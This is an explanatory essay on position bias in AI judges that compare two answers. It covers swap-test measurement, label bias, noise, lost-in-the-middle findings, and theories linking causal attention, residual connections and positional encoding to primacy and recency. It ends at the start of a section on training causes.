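# Do primacy and recency effects in transformers explain position bias in AI judges?

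## Pairwise judging, position bias and serial-position effects

Developers now use large language models to grade the output of other models. In one common method, pairwise comparison, a model called the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer. The judge's verdict often changes when the two answers swap places and nothing else changes. Researchers call this well-documented fault position bias.

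Many language models also use information near the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Human memory for lists has a similar pattern, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. People recall the first items well (primacy) and the last items well (recency). Position bias in judges may be the same phenomenon in a list of only two items, but that connection needs to be argued for.

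### What a judge reads

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published a judge prompt along with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chatbots. A typical prompt of this kind contains, in order:

1. Instructions, which tell the judge to be impartial, to weigh such things as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to ignore the order of the answers.
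2. The user's question.
3. The first answer, between marker lines that attribute it to "Assistant A".
4. The second answer, between marker lines that attribute it to "Assistant B".
5. A request for a verdict: A, B or a tie, often after a short explanation.

The positions of items 3 and 4 are the two slots. Templates vary in how they order the items. Zheng and colleagues put the request for a verdict in the opening instructions, so the second answer comes last. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, put the question and answers first and all the instructions after them, and asked for two scores out of ten before any explanation. Both templates include an instruction to disregard the order of the answers, but this didn't eliminate position bias.

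These verdicts matter because other results, such as model rankings, depend on them. Arena-Hard, a widely used leaderboard, ranks models by having a judge compare their answers to 500 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model (Ayyagari, 2026, *Pinned and Still Unstable*). If a candidate's answers always appear in the same slot, any preference the judge has for that slot biases the candidate's score. Wang and colleagues found that, with ChatGPT as the judge, the small open model Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2 of 80 questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second.

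Judges are also used in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model ranks candidate answers, and the ranking becomes the reward for the model being trained. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, note that this greatly reduces human annotation but introduces position bias. Part of the reward then depends on where an answer appeared in the judge's prompt. This error is systematic when the order is fixed, and randomizing the order turns it into noise.

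### The swap test

The standard way to detect position bias is to ask twice. The judge sees the pair in one order, then in the other, and the experimenter checks whether the same answer won. When a different answer wins, the verdict has flipped. Suppose a judge goes through 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed, and the results fall out like this:

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for first slot | Verdicts for second slot |
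|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins both times | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins both times | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Second slot wins both times | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The flip rate is (30 + 10) / 100, or 40%, which doesn't show the direction of the bias. The judge chose the first slot both times in 30 of the flips and the second slot both times in 10. The first slot won 60% of all 200 verdicts, ten percentage points above an even split.

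The same 40% flip rate can go with different shares of verdicts for the first slot. If the 40 flips had split 20 and 20 between the slots, the first slot would have won exactly half the verdicts, and the judge would have shown no overall preference for either slot. If all 40 had gone to the first slot, its share would have been 70%. The flip rate measures how often order matters, but only the direction of the flips shows whether the judge consistently favors one slot, which is needed to distinguish primacy from recency. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) make the same point about their own measure in *Will the Judge Flip?*, noting that a flip on one pair may come from a standing preference for a slot or from something peculiar to that comparison.

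Studies report these quantities under various names. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) call the share of unflipped pairs "position consistency" and measure direction as "preference fairness", on a scale from −1 (every pair goes to the first slot) to +1 (every pair goes to the second). For two answers, their formula reduces to the number of second-slot flips minus the number of first-slot flips, divided by the number of pairs. The judge in the table would score (10 − 30) / 100 = −0.20. Among the 15 judges they tested, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same consistency on MT-Bench, 0.70, but scored 0.22 and 0.06 on direction, a difference that flip rates alone would not show.

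A judge with little overall preference for the first slot can still change its verdict often when the answers are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures only how far the first slot's share of wins departs from one half, which ranges across its 21 judges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If every verdict names a winner, this departure can be at most half the flip rate, so the Qwen model must flip on at least 38% of pairs. The Gemini model could flip rarely, or it could flip often but favor each slot about equally.

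Graded verdicts make it possible to separate a judge's preference for an answer from its preference for a slot within a single pair. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2 (the answer in the first slot is much better) through 0 (a tie) to −2 (the answer in the second slot is much better). Let *q* be the judge's preference for a given answer and *b* its preference for the first slot. The verdict is *q* + *b* when that answer is in the first slot and −*q* + *b* after the swap, because only the answer preference changes sign. Half the difference between the two verdicts is *q*, and half their sum is *b*. For example, a judge that returns +2 and then −1 has *q* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5. This pair counts as unflipped because the same answer won both times, even though the slot affected the verdicts. Counting flips therefore detects a slot preference only when it is strong enough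 to outweigh the difference in quality. The method assumes that the steps between grades are equal, and its estimates become less accurate near the ends of the scale because verdicts cannot go beyond ±2.

### The first reports

Two papers brought position bias in AI judges to wide attention in the spring of 2023. In one, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of ChatGPT and Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 46.3% of the pairs with ChatGPT, but only 5.0% of those with Alpaca-13B. With ChatGPT as judge, the figures were 82.5% and 52.5%. GPT-4 tended to favour the answer shown first, and ChatGPT the one shown second.

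To make the test harder, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each question twice and had judges compare the two answers, which people can sometimes barely tell apart. GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0% of pairs, favoured the first slot on 30.0% and the second on 5.0%. GPT-3.5 favoured the first slot on 50.0% and the second on 1.2%. In the other paper, however, the same model, used as ChatGPT, leaned towards the second slot. The two papers used different templates and different answers, and either could explain the conflicting results. The direction of the bias does not seem to be a fixed property of a model.

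Zheng and colleagues suspected that the training data or the models' left-to-right design caused position bias, and noted that people show it too, but left the question open. The bias persists in newer models. In October 2026, Shaik and colleagues reported flip rates between 31.5% and 50.4% for four small open judges on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs.

### Labels and noise

A preference for the first slot is easy to confuse with a preference for the letter A. The usual prompt labels the first answer "Assistant A", so a judge that tends to produce the token "A" will appear to favour the first slot. This is label bias, and it may be unrelated to how the judge processes the answers.

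In multiple-choice questions, bias toward a label can be larger than bias toward a position. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how much 20 models' success at finding the correct option varied with its letter (A, B, C or D). For GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU, a broad exam, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that "B" could mark any position in the list, only reduced it to 5.1. Removing the letters reduced it to 1.0, which means that most of the effect came from them. Some other models, including LLaMA-30B, kept a marked preference for certain positions even when the letters were removed.

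Judges can prefer a slot regardless of its label, though any single measurement of this preference may contain some label bias. Zheng and colleagues repeated their test after renaming the assistants. Claude-v1 had favoured the first slot on 75.0% of pairs and the second on none. With new names it favoured the first on 11.2% and the second on 28.7%, so much of its apparent primacy was a bias towards a name. GPT-4's first-slot share barely changed, from 30.0% to 28.7%. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model that picked the best image from a small pool, and replaced the letter labels with two-character codes unrelated to order. The model still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, where an even spread would give 27.8%.

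Experimenters must also rule out random variation. They usually set a judge's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. Shaik and colleagues ran judges on their own machines with that randomness off. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Verdicts are less consistent on commercial services. Ayyagari sent identical prompts ten times to each of four judges on a cloud platform, at temperature zero, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

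Noise of that size inflates flip rates. If a judge has no slot preference and each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, it will flip when exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of pairs. On average, these flips favor each slot equally, so noise raises the flip rate but leaves the net slot preference near zero. A 40% flip rate is well above what this noise would produce. A 5% flip rate from a cloud service is weak evidence of position bias without repeated runs for comparison.

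### How a transformer reads the prompt

Nearly all current judges are transformers, and order enters a transformer's computation in a few specific places. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its representation. A stack of layers then revises these representations in turn. The model uses the final token's representation after the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt calls for an immediate verdict, the probabilities of "A" and "B" determine it. If the judge writes an explanation first, that explanation is added to the text after the prompt, and the verdict is computed from the end of the combined text.

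Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, token *i* produces a query, and every token *j* produces a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The match between query *i* and key *j* gives a score *s*(*i*, *j*), and the model converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

*w*(*i*, *j*) = exp *s*(*i*, *j*) / Σₘ exp *s*(*i*, *m*)

Token *i* then receives the average of the values, weighted by *w*. Three further features decide how position matters.

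The causal mask restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens, so the sum above runs only over *m* ≤ *i*. The first token can attend only to itself, while the thousandth can attend to a thousand tokens. A judge model therefore builds its representation of the first answer without access to the second, but it can use the first answer when it builds its representation of the second. Swapping the answers changes which one the model processes with access to the other.

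A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so each token's representation *x* becomes *x* + *f*(*x*), where *f* is the function the layer computes. Each token's representation therefore keeps much of its own content from layer to layer, even as layers add information from other tokens.

Transformers use positional encoding because an attention score based only on the content of two tokens would be the same at any distance. The common method, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If query *i* rotates by *iθ* and key *j* by *jθ*, their score depends on the difference, (*i* − *j*)*θ*, which reflects how far apart the tokens are. A real model uses many values of *θ* at once, so some parts of each query and key rotate faster than others.

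The causal mask and positional encoding make a token's position matter regardless of its content. The residual connection works the same way at every position, but it affects how much of a token's own content remains after the mixing that the other two shape. None of these mechanisms is specific to slots or answers, so a general account of position in transformers might also apply to AI judges.

### Lost in the middle

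The best-known evidence for a serial-position effect in language models comes from 2023, when Liu, Lin and colleagues published *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave models each question together with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, which a search system had picked for their relevance to the question. The experimenters moved the useful passage through the list and recorded how often the model's reply contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, accuracy (in per cent) was as follows:

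| Place of the useful passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 68.6 |
| 5th | 57.2 | 55.9 | 51.8 | 57.4 |
| 10th | 53.8 | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.3 |
| 15th | 55.4 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 52.5 |
| 20th | 63.2 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 55.0 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy followed a clear U-shaped curve as the position of the useful passage changed. With that passage in tenth place, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory, with no passages. The curve was much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, and LongChat-13B's accuracy hardly rose again at the end.

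Liu and colleagues found the resemblance to human memory surprising, because attention can in principle reach any token in the text equally well. They tried a few variations to find the cause. MPT-30B showed the U-shaped pattern both before and after instruction tuning. Among the Llama 2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version favoured only the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions favoured both ends. Flan-UL2, which reads its input with an encoder that has no causal mask, varied by only 1.9 points on texts within its training length, but on longer texts it too did worse in the middle. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model handles a long text.

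### From twenty documents to two answers

Even taken at face value, a U-shaped curve over twenty documents does not predict which of two adjacent answers will win, because one is nearer the beginning of the prompt, the other is nearer the end, and the curve is high at both ends. Any prediction has to come from which end is higher, and that differs by model in the table above: GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with the first position than the last, MPT-30B-Instruct did better with the last, and Claude-1.3 showed almost no difference. Such predictions are also unreliable. GPT-3.5-Turbo's advantage at the beginning fits its behaviour as a judge under one of the 2023 templates but contradicts its behaviour under the other.

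The tasks differ as well. In the document experiment, one passage holds the answer, and using it more can only help. A judge has to read both answers, and it is not obvious that it will prefer the one it uses more. Using an answer more might bring out its merits if it is good or its mistakes if it is poor. Explaining a slot preference by a serial-position effect therefore requires assuming that greater influence on the output counts in an answer's favour.

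There are four explanations of the bias, and more than one may hold for the same judge. The architectural explanation is that the causal mask, residual connections and positional encoding give some positions more influence on the output regardless of content, and that this imbalance affects the verdict. The training explanation is that models learn to favour a slot from data in which order carried information or one position won more often. A third explanation is that position is a default that decides the verdict only when the judge finds too little difference in quality between the answers. The fourth is that models resemble human raters, who are also influenced by order when they compare things. Models might share this tendency or have learned it from human writing and ratings.

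## The case that transformer architecture causes the bias

If transformer architecture causes position bias, some part of it must respond to a token's position. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a process of elimination to identify two such parts, the causal mask and the positional encoding. Several theorists have since tried to calculate the direction and strength of each one's effect.

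### Where order enters the computation

Most of a transformer handles tokens one at a time. The projections that turn a representation into a query, a key and a value apply the same matrices at every position. So does the feed-forward network, a small network in each layer that revises one token's representation without looking at the others. Layer normalisation, which rescales each representation to a standard size, also works token by token. If a token moves and its representation stays the same, all of these return the same result as before. That leaves attention, which Wang and colleagues write, in slightly different notation, as:

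*Q*ₚ = PE(*Q*, positions) and *K*ₚ = PE(*K*, positions)

*H* = [softmax(*Q*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ / √*d*) ⊙ *M*] *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and *d* is the length of a query. PE is the positional encoding. *M* is the causal mask, a grid with ones where the row's token may attend to the column's token and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. (Software normally applies the mask before the softmax, so that the weights still sum to one.) *H* is the output. Position appears only in PE and *M*.

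The two prompts in a swap test contain the same tokens in a different order. Without the mask and the encoding, swapping the answers would reorder the rows of *H* but not change their contents. The final token's row, from which the model computes its verdict, would be identical for both prompts. Any difference between the two verdicts must therefore come from the mask or the encoding. Within its scope, this argument is close to a proof, and Wang and colleagues used it to design an inference method whose output cannot depend on the order of the answers.

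The elimination argument shows that order enters the computation through the attention mask and the positional encoding, but this does not establish that the architecture causes the bias. A judge needs order information to read each answer as more than a bag of words and to match each answer to its label. A bias learned from data would depend on the same information. If a judge had learned in training that the first answer usually wins, it could favour that answer only by using the mask and the encoding to detect which came first. Supporting the architectural explanation in particular requires showing that the mask and the encoding favour certain positions whatever the model has learned.

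Wang and colleagues offer some evidence for an architectural cause. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the lost-in-the-middle test with 20 documents, and compared ordinary inference with a version that kept RoPE but prevented the documents from attending to one another. From the difference, they inferred that causal attention generally favours text near the start of the prompt, while RoPE generally favours text near the end. The last position was an exception. They tested only one model on one task, and the model was already trained.

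### Attention alone favours the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, supplied a direction for the mask. They studied a stripped-down transformer with attention layers only, and no residual connections or feed-forward networks. In such a network, each layer replaces a token's representation with a weighted average over itself and earlier tokens, so the effect of many layers is a product of attention matrices:

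*P* = *A*⁽ᵗ⁾ ⋯ *A*⁽¹⁾*A*⁽⁰⁾

The entry *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of token *i*'s final content that comes from input token *j*. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns what happens to these shares as layers accumulate. For every token *i*, the share from the first token tends to 1. For any later token *j*, the share shrinks at least exponentially:

*P*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)ᵗ

Here *C* is a constant below one, and *ε* is a lower bound on the attention weights. The theorem assumes that the matrices that produce queries and keys are bounded, which keeps the scores within a fixed range. Softmax turns scores in that range into weights of at least *ε*, so every token places at least that much weight on each token it can attend to.

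Counting paths shows why. Information from an early token can reach the last one directly or through any of the tokens in between, and each added layer allows one more stop on the way. The mask lets information stay at a token or move forward, but never back, so there are (*t* + *i* − *j*) choose (*i* − *j*) paths from token *j* to token *i* in *t* + 1 layers. The table below gives the number of paths for a text of four tokens, and the share of the fourth token's content that comes from each token if every token divides its attention equally among the tokens available to it.

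| Input token | Paths, 2 layers | Share, 2 layers | Paths, 6 layers | Share, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 52.1% | 56 | 95.7% |
| 2nd | 3 | 27.1% | 21 | 3.9% |
| 3rd | 2 | 14.6% | 6 | 0.3% |
| 4th | 1 | 6.3% | 1 | 0.02% |

The imbalance in this example builds up over repeated layers, even though no single layer gives early tokens more weight. The fourth token attends equally to all four tokens at every layer. But the first token can attend only to itself, so it never takes in information from the others, while every other token takes in a little more of the first at each layer.

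Wu and colleagues found that restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. They also proposed that the process explains attention sinks, the tokens (usually the first) that receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning.

They then trained small attention-only networks on an artificial task. The input was a row of eight items, each followed by its label, and then a query item. The network had to return the label of the item that matched the query. The matching item was equally likely to be anywhere in the row, so the training data did not favour any position. Much like in a swap test, they put identical items at two positions, measured accuracy when the first counted as correct and then when the second did, and took the difference. Networks with more layers favoured earlier positions more strongly, with every type of positional encoding.

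Taken literally, the theorem implies that a deep network would respond to the first token of its prompt and almost nothing else, but trained models plainly use the rest of the text. The theorem also explains little about position bias in judges, because the first token of a judge's prompt belongs to the instructions, which stay the same when the answers swap places.

### Residual connections and late text

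Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, traced the excess to the missing residual connections. They replaced each attention matrix *A* with a mixture of attention and the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every token as it was:

*R* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λA*

The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from layer to layer. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the network that Wu and colleagues studied, while a layer with *λ* = 0 moves no information. The network's influence profile is the final token's row in the product of the *R* matrices over all layers.

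One can picture the profile as the result of a random walk that starts at the final token and goes back through the layers. At each layer the walk takes an attention step with probability *λ*, landing on a token chosen according to the attention weights, and otherwise stays where it is. The token on which the walk ends is a source of the final token's content, and the probability of ending there is that token's influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove three results about this model, which translate into properties of the walk:

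- The causal mask pushes influence towards early tokens. An attention step can go back or stay, but it can never go forward, so adding layers can only move influence towards the start.
- Residual connections push influence towards late tokens. A smaller *λ* means fewer steps, and the walk ends nearer to where it began.
- Positional encoding pushes influence towards late tokens too, provided that it raises attention to nearby text. The steps are then shorter.

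The proofs assume that later tokens attend, on the whole, to later text than earlier tokens do. The attention patterns of real models, averaged over many texts, very nearly satisfy this assumption.

In the same model, whether influence collapses onto the first token depends on the sum of *λ* over all layers, which is the average number of attention steps in the walk. Later tokens keep some influence if that sum stays finite as layers are added, but the first token ends up with all of it if the sum grows without limit, as it does for any fixed *λ* above zero. A residual connection alone therefore doesn't prevent the collapse in a very deep network, because the outcome depends on the connection's weight relative to attention.

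Older methods set *λ* to one half in every layer. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated it from the model instead, by comparing the size of the representation that a layer receives with the size of the update that attention adds. Their formula is:

*λ* = (‖output‖ + ‖update‖ − ‖input‖) / (2‖output‖)

Suppose the input has length 10 and the update, at right angles to the input, has length 2. The output then has length 10.2, and *λ* is about 0.11. In a network of 30 such layers, the walk would take a little over three steps on average, compared with 15 if *λ* were one half.

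To test the theory, they measured influence in ten trained models with between 3 and 176 billion parameters. For each input token, they computed how sharply the probability of the predicted next word responds to a small change in that token's initial representation. They averaged the results over about a thousand 256-token texts from each of three collections, which gave 30 combinations of model and collection. They then compared the predicted and measured profiles by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The average distance was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.60 for the version with *λ* fixed at one half. With estimated values of *λ*, it fell to 0.09, and the predicted profiles, like the measured ones, were broad and often U-shaped.

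The agreement held on texts of 2,048 tokens, where distances ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. It also held with another measure of influence, the change in the predicted word's score when a single token is blanked out. As a more demanding check, Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted whether influence at each end of the text would rise or fall. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

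This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections shapes how influence spreads over a text. An error of 0.09 corresponds to 90 tokens in a prompt of 1,000, which is accurate enough to locate the bulk of the influence. But the theory could still rank two neighbouring answers in a judge's prompt incorrectly, because a small average distance is compatible with local errors in the shape of the curve. The three forces also don't have to produce a U-shape. In a three-token counterexample that meets all the theory's conditions, the middle token receives 84% of the influence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) uses a different mathematical approach to show that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone forces a U-shape, and that a dip in the middle follows only under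 further conditions on the model and its data.

It is also debatable how much of this fit is due to architecture, because the values of *λ* come from trained models. For models with RoPE, the attention patterns do too, since removing the content of queries and keys would also remove the positional signal. Herasimchyk and colleagues could remove content and keep the mask and the encoding only for models with ALiBi, an encoding that subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) called an earlier version of the argument partly circular because it used trained values of *λ*, and set out to exclude the effects of training.

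### The profile of an untrained network

A transformer starts training with random parameters, so its queries and keys are unrelated and their match scores are all close to zero. Each token therefore spreads its attention almost evenly over itself and everything before it. The four-token table above is based on the same assumption of even attention, and Chowdhury used it to derive an exact formula for long texts.

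Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In terms of the walk, an attention step from position *y* lands anywhere between 0 and *y* with equal probability. After one step from the end of the text the walk could be anywhere, and the influence density is flat. After two it has probably gone further back, since the second step starts from wherever the first one landed. In a network of *H* layers without residual connections, the density is:

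*ρ*(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)ᴴ⁻¹ / (*H* − 1)!

For two or more layers this rises without limit towards the start of the text and falls to zero at the end. With residual connections, the number of attention steps varies. If *α* is the weight on attention, playing the same role as *λ* but equal in all layers, the probability of exactly *r* steps is:

*w*(*r*) = (*H* choose *r*) *α*ʳ(1 − *α*)ᴴ⁻ʳ

The full profile is a spike of size (1 − *α*)ᴴ on the final token, from walks that never take a step, plus the sum over *r* from 1 to *H* of *w*(*r*) × (ln 1/*x*)ʳ⁻¹ / (*r* − 1)!. The spike at the end and the rise at the start make a lopsided U.

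Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with 24 layers, on texts of 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between predicted and measured influence was 0.99. Removing RoPE from the untrained network left the ranking of positions almost unchanged, again with a correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models, which encode position differently, also showed a U-shape.

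Training widened the gap between the peaks and the trough of Qwen2-0.5B's profile from roughly a factor of 100 to roughly 1,000. The spike at the end widened to cover the last 10 to 15% of the text. Sharp local peaks also appeared where one document ended and another began, even with no marker between them. A judge's prompt has several such boundaries, so a smooth curve is at best a rough guide to how influence is distributed within it.

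These results show that a U-shaped influence profile can arise without training data. They are weaker evidence that architecture causes the U-shape in a trained model, because training could replace the original U-shape with one that has different causes. Wu and colleagues found something like this in their small networks, where accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data had favoured both ends of the sequence. Their finding and Chowdhury's can both be right, because Wu's networks had no residual connections, and Wu measured accuracy while Chowdhury measured influence.

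Measurements on trained models support the view that position matters apart from meaning. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) estimated how much each position contributes to predicting the next word at each layer, and the resulting profiles stayed stable even when the words were scrambled. Recency grew steadily with depth, while primacy was slight and faded. Wu and colleagues linked depth to primacy instead, but they measured something different. By the upper layers, attention has already carried information from early tokens into the representations of late ones, so late positions will matter more there even when the information came from the start. Rahimi and colleagues also found more recency for function words such as "the" and more primacy for content words, which a theory based only on position cannot explain.

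### The dispute over positional encoding

The theorists agree that the causal mask favours early text, and those who include residual connections agree that these favour late text. They disagree about positional encoding. Wang and colleagues treat it as one of the two causes of position bias. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat it as one of three forces, and in their theory it strengthens recency whenever it favours nearby text. Chowdhury argues that the U-shape does not depend on positional encoding, and that flattening RoPE does not address the underlying cause.

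Much of the conflict comes from studying models at different stages of training. RoPE rotates queries and keys. In an untrained network these are random vectors, and rotating them leaves them just as random, so RoPE has no systematic effect on attention. Once training has given queries and keys consistent directions, rotating them changes how well they match, and attention starts to depend on the distance between tokens. Chowdhury's result explains where a U-shape can come from but leaves open how much RoPE adds in the models used as judges.

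For a judge, that contribution could decide which slot has the advantage. Wu and colleagues worked out the contest between mask and encoding for ALiBi. Let *m* be the penalty per token of distance. In an attention-only network of *t* + 1 layers, a token *x* places before the final one has an influence roughly proportional to:

(*t* + *x* choose *x*) × e⁻ᵐˣ

The first factor, a count of paths, grows with distance, and the second shrinks. Their product peaks at a distance of about *t* / (eᵐ − 1) tokens. For example, a 25-layer network might read a prompt that ends with two 300-token answers and a 100-token request for a verdict. A penalty of 0.1 puts the peak about 230 tokens before the end, inside the second answer. Halving the penalty to 0.05 moves the peak to about 470 tokens before the end, inside the first answer, which reverses the predicted direction of the bias. Real models use a different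 penalty in each attention head, and the formula holds only up to constant factors, so neither figure describes an actual judge.

In their analysis, RoPE behaves similarly, but with a much gentler decay, if the model relies mainly on the slowly rotating parts of queries and keys. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, reached a compatible result for transformers that recommend products from a customer's history. The recommendations tilt towards older or newer purchases depending on the effective strength of the positional signal.

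### Two answers in a 1,000-token prompt

Chowdhury's formula is simple enough to apply to a judge's prompt by hand. Suppose the prompt has 300 tokens of instructions and question, followed by two answers of 300 tokens each and a closing request of 100. The first answer runs from 0.3 to 0.6 of the way through the text, and the second from 0.6 to 0.9.

With two layers and no residual connections, the density is ln(1/*x*). The influence of everything up to position *x* is the area under that curve, *F*(*x*) = *x*(1 + ln 1/*x*). This gives:

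- *F*(0.3) = 0.3 × (1 + 1.204) = 0.661
- *F*(0.6) = 0.6 × (1 + 0.511) = 0.906
- *F*(0.9) = 0.9 × (1 + 0.105) = 0.995

The first answer's influence is *F*(0.6) − *F*(0.3) = 0.245, nearly three times the second's, which is *F*(0.9) − *F*(0.6) = 0.088.

With residual connections at a mixing weight of one half, the walk takes no step with probability 1/4, one step with probability 1/2 and two steps with probability 1/4. If it takes no step, all the influence stays on the final token, which is in the closing request, so neither answer gets any. One step spreads influence evenly, so each answer gets 0.3. Two steps give the first answer 0.245 and the second 0.088, as calculated above. The total is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.245 = 0.211 for the first answer and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.088 = 0.172 for the second. The first answer still has more influence than the second, but less than a quarter more.

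The next table adds two deeper networks, calculated in the same way.

| Network | Opening text | First answer | Second answer | Closing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, no residual connections | 0.661 | 0.245 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| 2 layers, mixing weight 1/2 | 0.315 | 0.211 | 0.172 | 0.301 |
| 6 layers, no residual connections | 0.998 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 24 layers, mixing weight 1/12 | 0.565 | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.152 |

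Without residual connections, six layers move nearly all influence to the shared opening text. The first answer has almost a hundred times the influence of the second, but together they have about 0.15% of the total, so the ratio matters little. Keeping the mixing weight at one half only delays this, since each answer would get less than 0.01% at 24 layers. In the last row, where an average of two attention steps is spread over 24 layers, the first answer has about 1.6 times the influence of the second.

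When the request comes at the end of the prompt, the formula always favours the first answer over the second. The density falls steadily from the start of the text to just before the end, and the only thing that offsets this is the spike on the final token, which belongs to the request. If the request moves to the top of the prompt, so that the second answer comes last, then with two layers and a mixing weight of one half the first answer gets 0.196 and the second gets 0.413, which includes the whole spike. In practice, chat software adds a marker after the prompt, and the spike would fall on that. But in the trained model that Chowdhury measured, the peak at the end covered the last 10 to 15% of the text, which would include a good part of the second answer.

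The architectural explanation therefore seems to predict more recency bias when the second answer comes last in the prompt than when instructions follow it. In the conflicting 2023 results, GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, favouring the first slot when the second answer came last and the second slot when the instructions came last. These results don't support the prediction, but they are a poor test of it because the two experiments also used different answers. The variation among judges is also hard to explain by architecture, since most share the same basic design but differ in which slot they favour. Differences in depth, mixing weights and encodings might account for this, but nobody has calculated their effect for a set of judges and compared the result with the judges' verdicts.

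### From influence to approval

Even if we knew the exact influence of every input token, we could not tell which answer a judge prefers. Herasimchyk and colleagues, like Chowdhury, measure influence by the size of the change in the output when an input token changes, not its direction. A token that makes the verdict "A" much more likely can have the same measured influence as one that makes it much less likely.

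A toy model shows how the slots' unequal influence can produce position bias. The judge gives each answer an impression score, positive if its merits stand out and negative if its faults do, then multiplies that score by the influence of the answer's slot and picks the answer with the higher result. With the influences calculated above for two layers and a mixing weight of one half, two good answers with impression scores of +1 get 0.211 in the first slot and 0.172 in the second. The first slot wins in both orders, which is primacy. Two poor answers with impression scores of −1 get −0.211 and −0.172. The network is unchanged, but the second slot now wins in both orders, which is recency, because the first slot's extra weight counts against a poor answer.

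The toy model also limits how often order should matter. When both impressions are positive, the verdict flips only if the stronger one is less than about 1.23 times the weaker (0.211 / 0.172). When one answer is good and the other bad, the verdict never flips, because the good answer's score is positive and the bad answer's score is negative in either order.

If one slot gives an answer more influence on the verdict, judges would consistently prefer that slot if answers usually make a positive impression, because more influence would then usually help. This is plausible for the fluent output of modern chatbots, and it implies that the preferred slot should change when both answers are visibly bad. Alternatively, a judge may produce its verdict partly by copying the label of whichever answer is most prominent in its computation. The preferred slot would then be the same whether the answers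 were good or bad.

Neither premise follows from the mathematics, and the theorists do not claim that either does. Chowdhury states that influence does not directly measure how accurately a model retrieves information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between their profiles and task performance to future work. In a pairwise comparison, an influence profile shows how strongly each answer affects the verdict, but not whether that effect favors the answer or counts against it.

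## The case that training causes the bias

According to the training explanation, models learn serial-position effects from examples in which position helps to predict the right output. Because training rewards particular outputs, it could teach a judge directly to prefer the answer in a given position. This avoids a gap in the architectural explanation, which leaves open whether an answer's greater influence on the judge counts in its favour.

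A model could learn the bias in pretraining, when it learns to predict ordinary text, or later, when developers tune it to follow instructions and compare answers. The evidence on how models acquire primacy and recency comes mostly from memory tasks, while the evidence on later tuning comes mostly from search systems, with a few results on judges.

### Two memory tasks and a U-shaped curve

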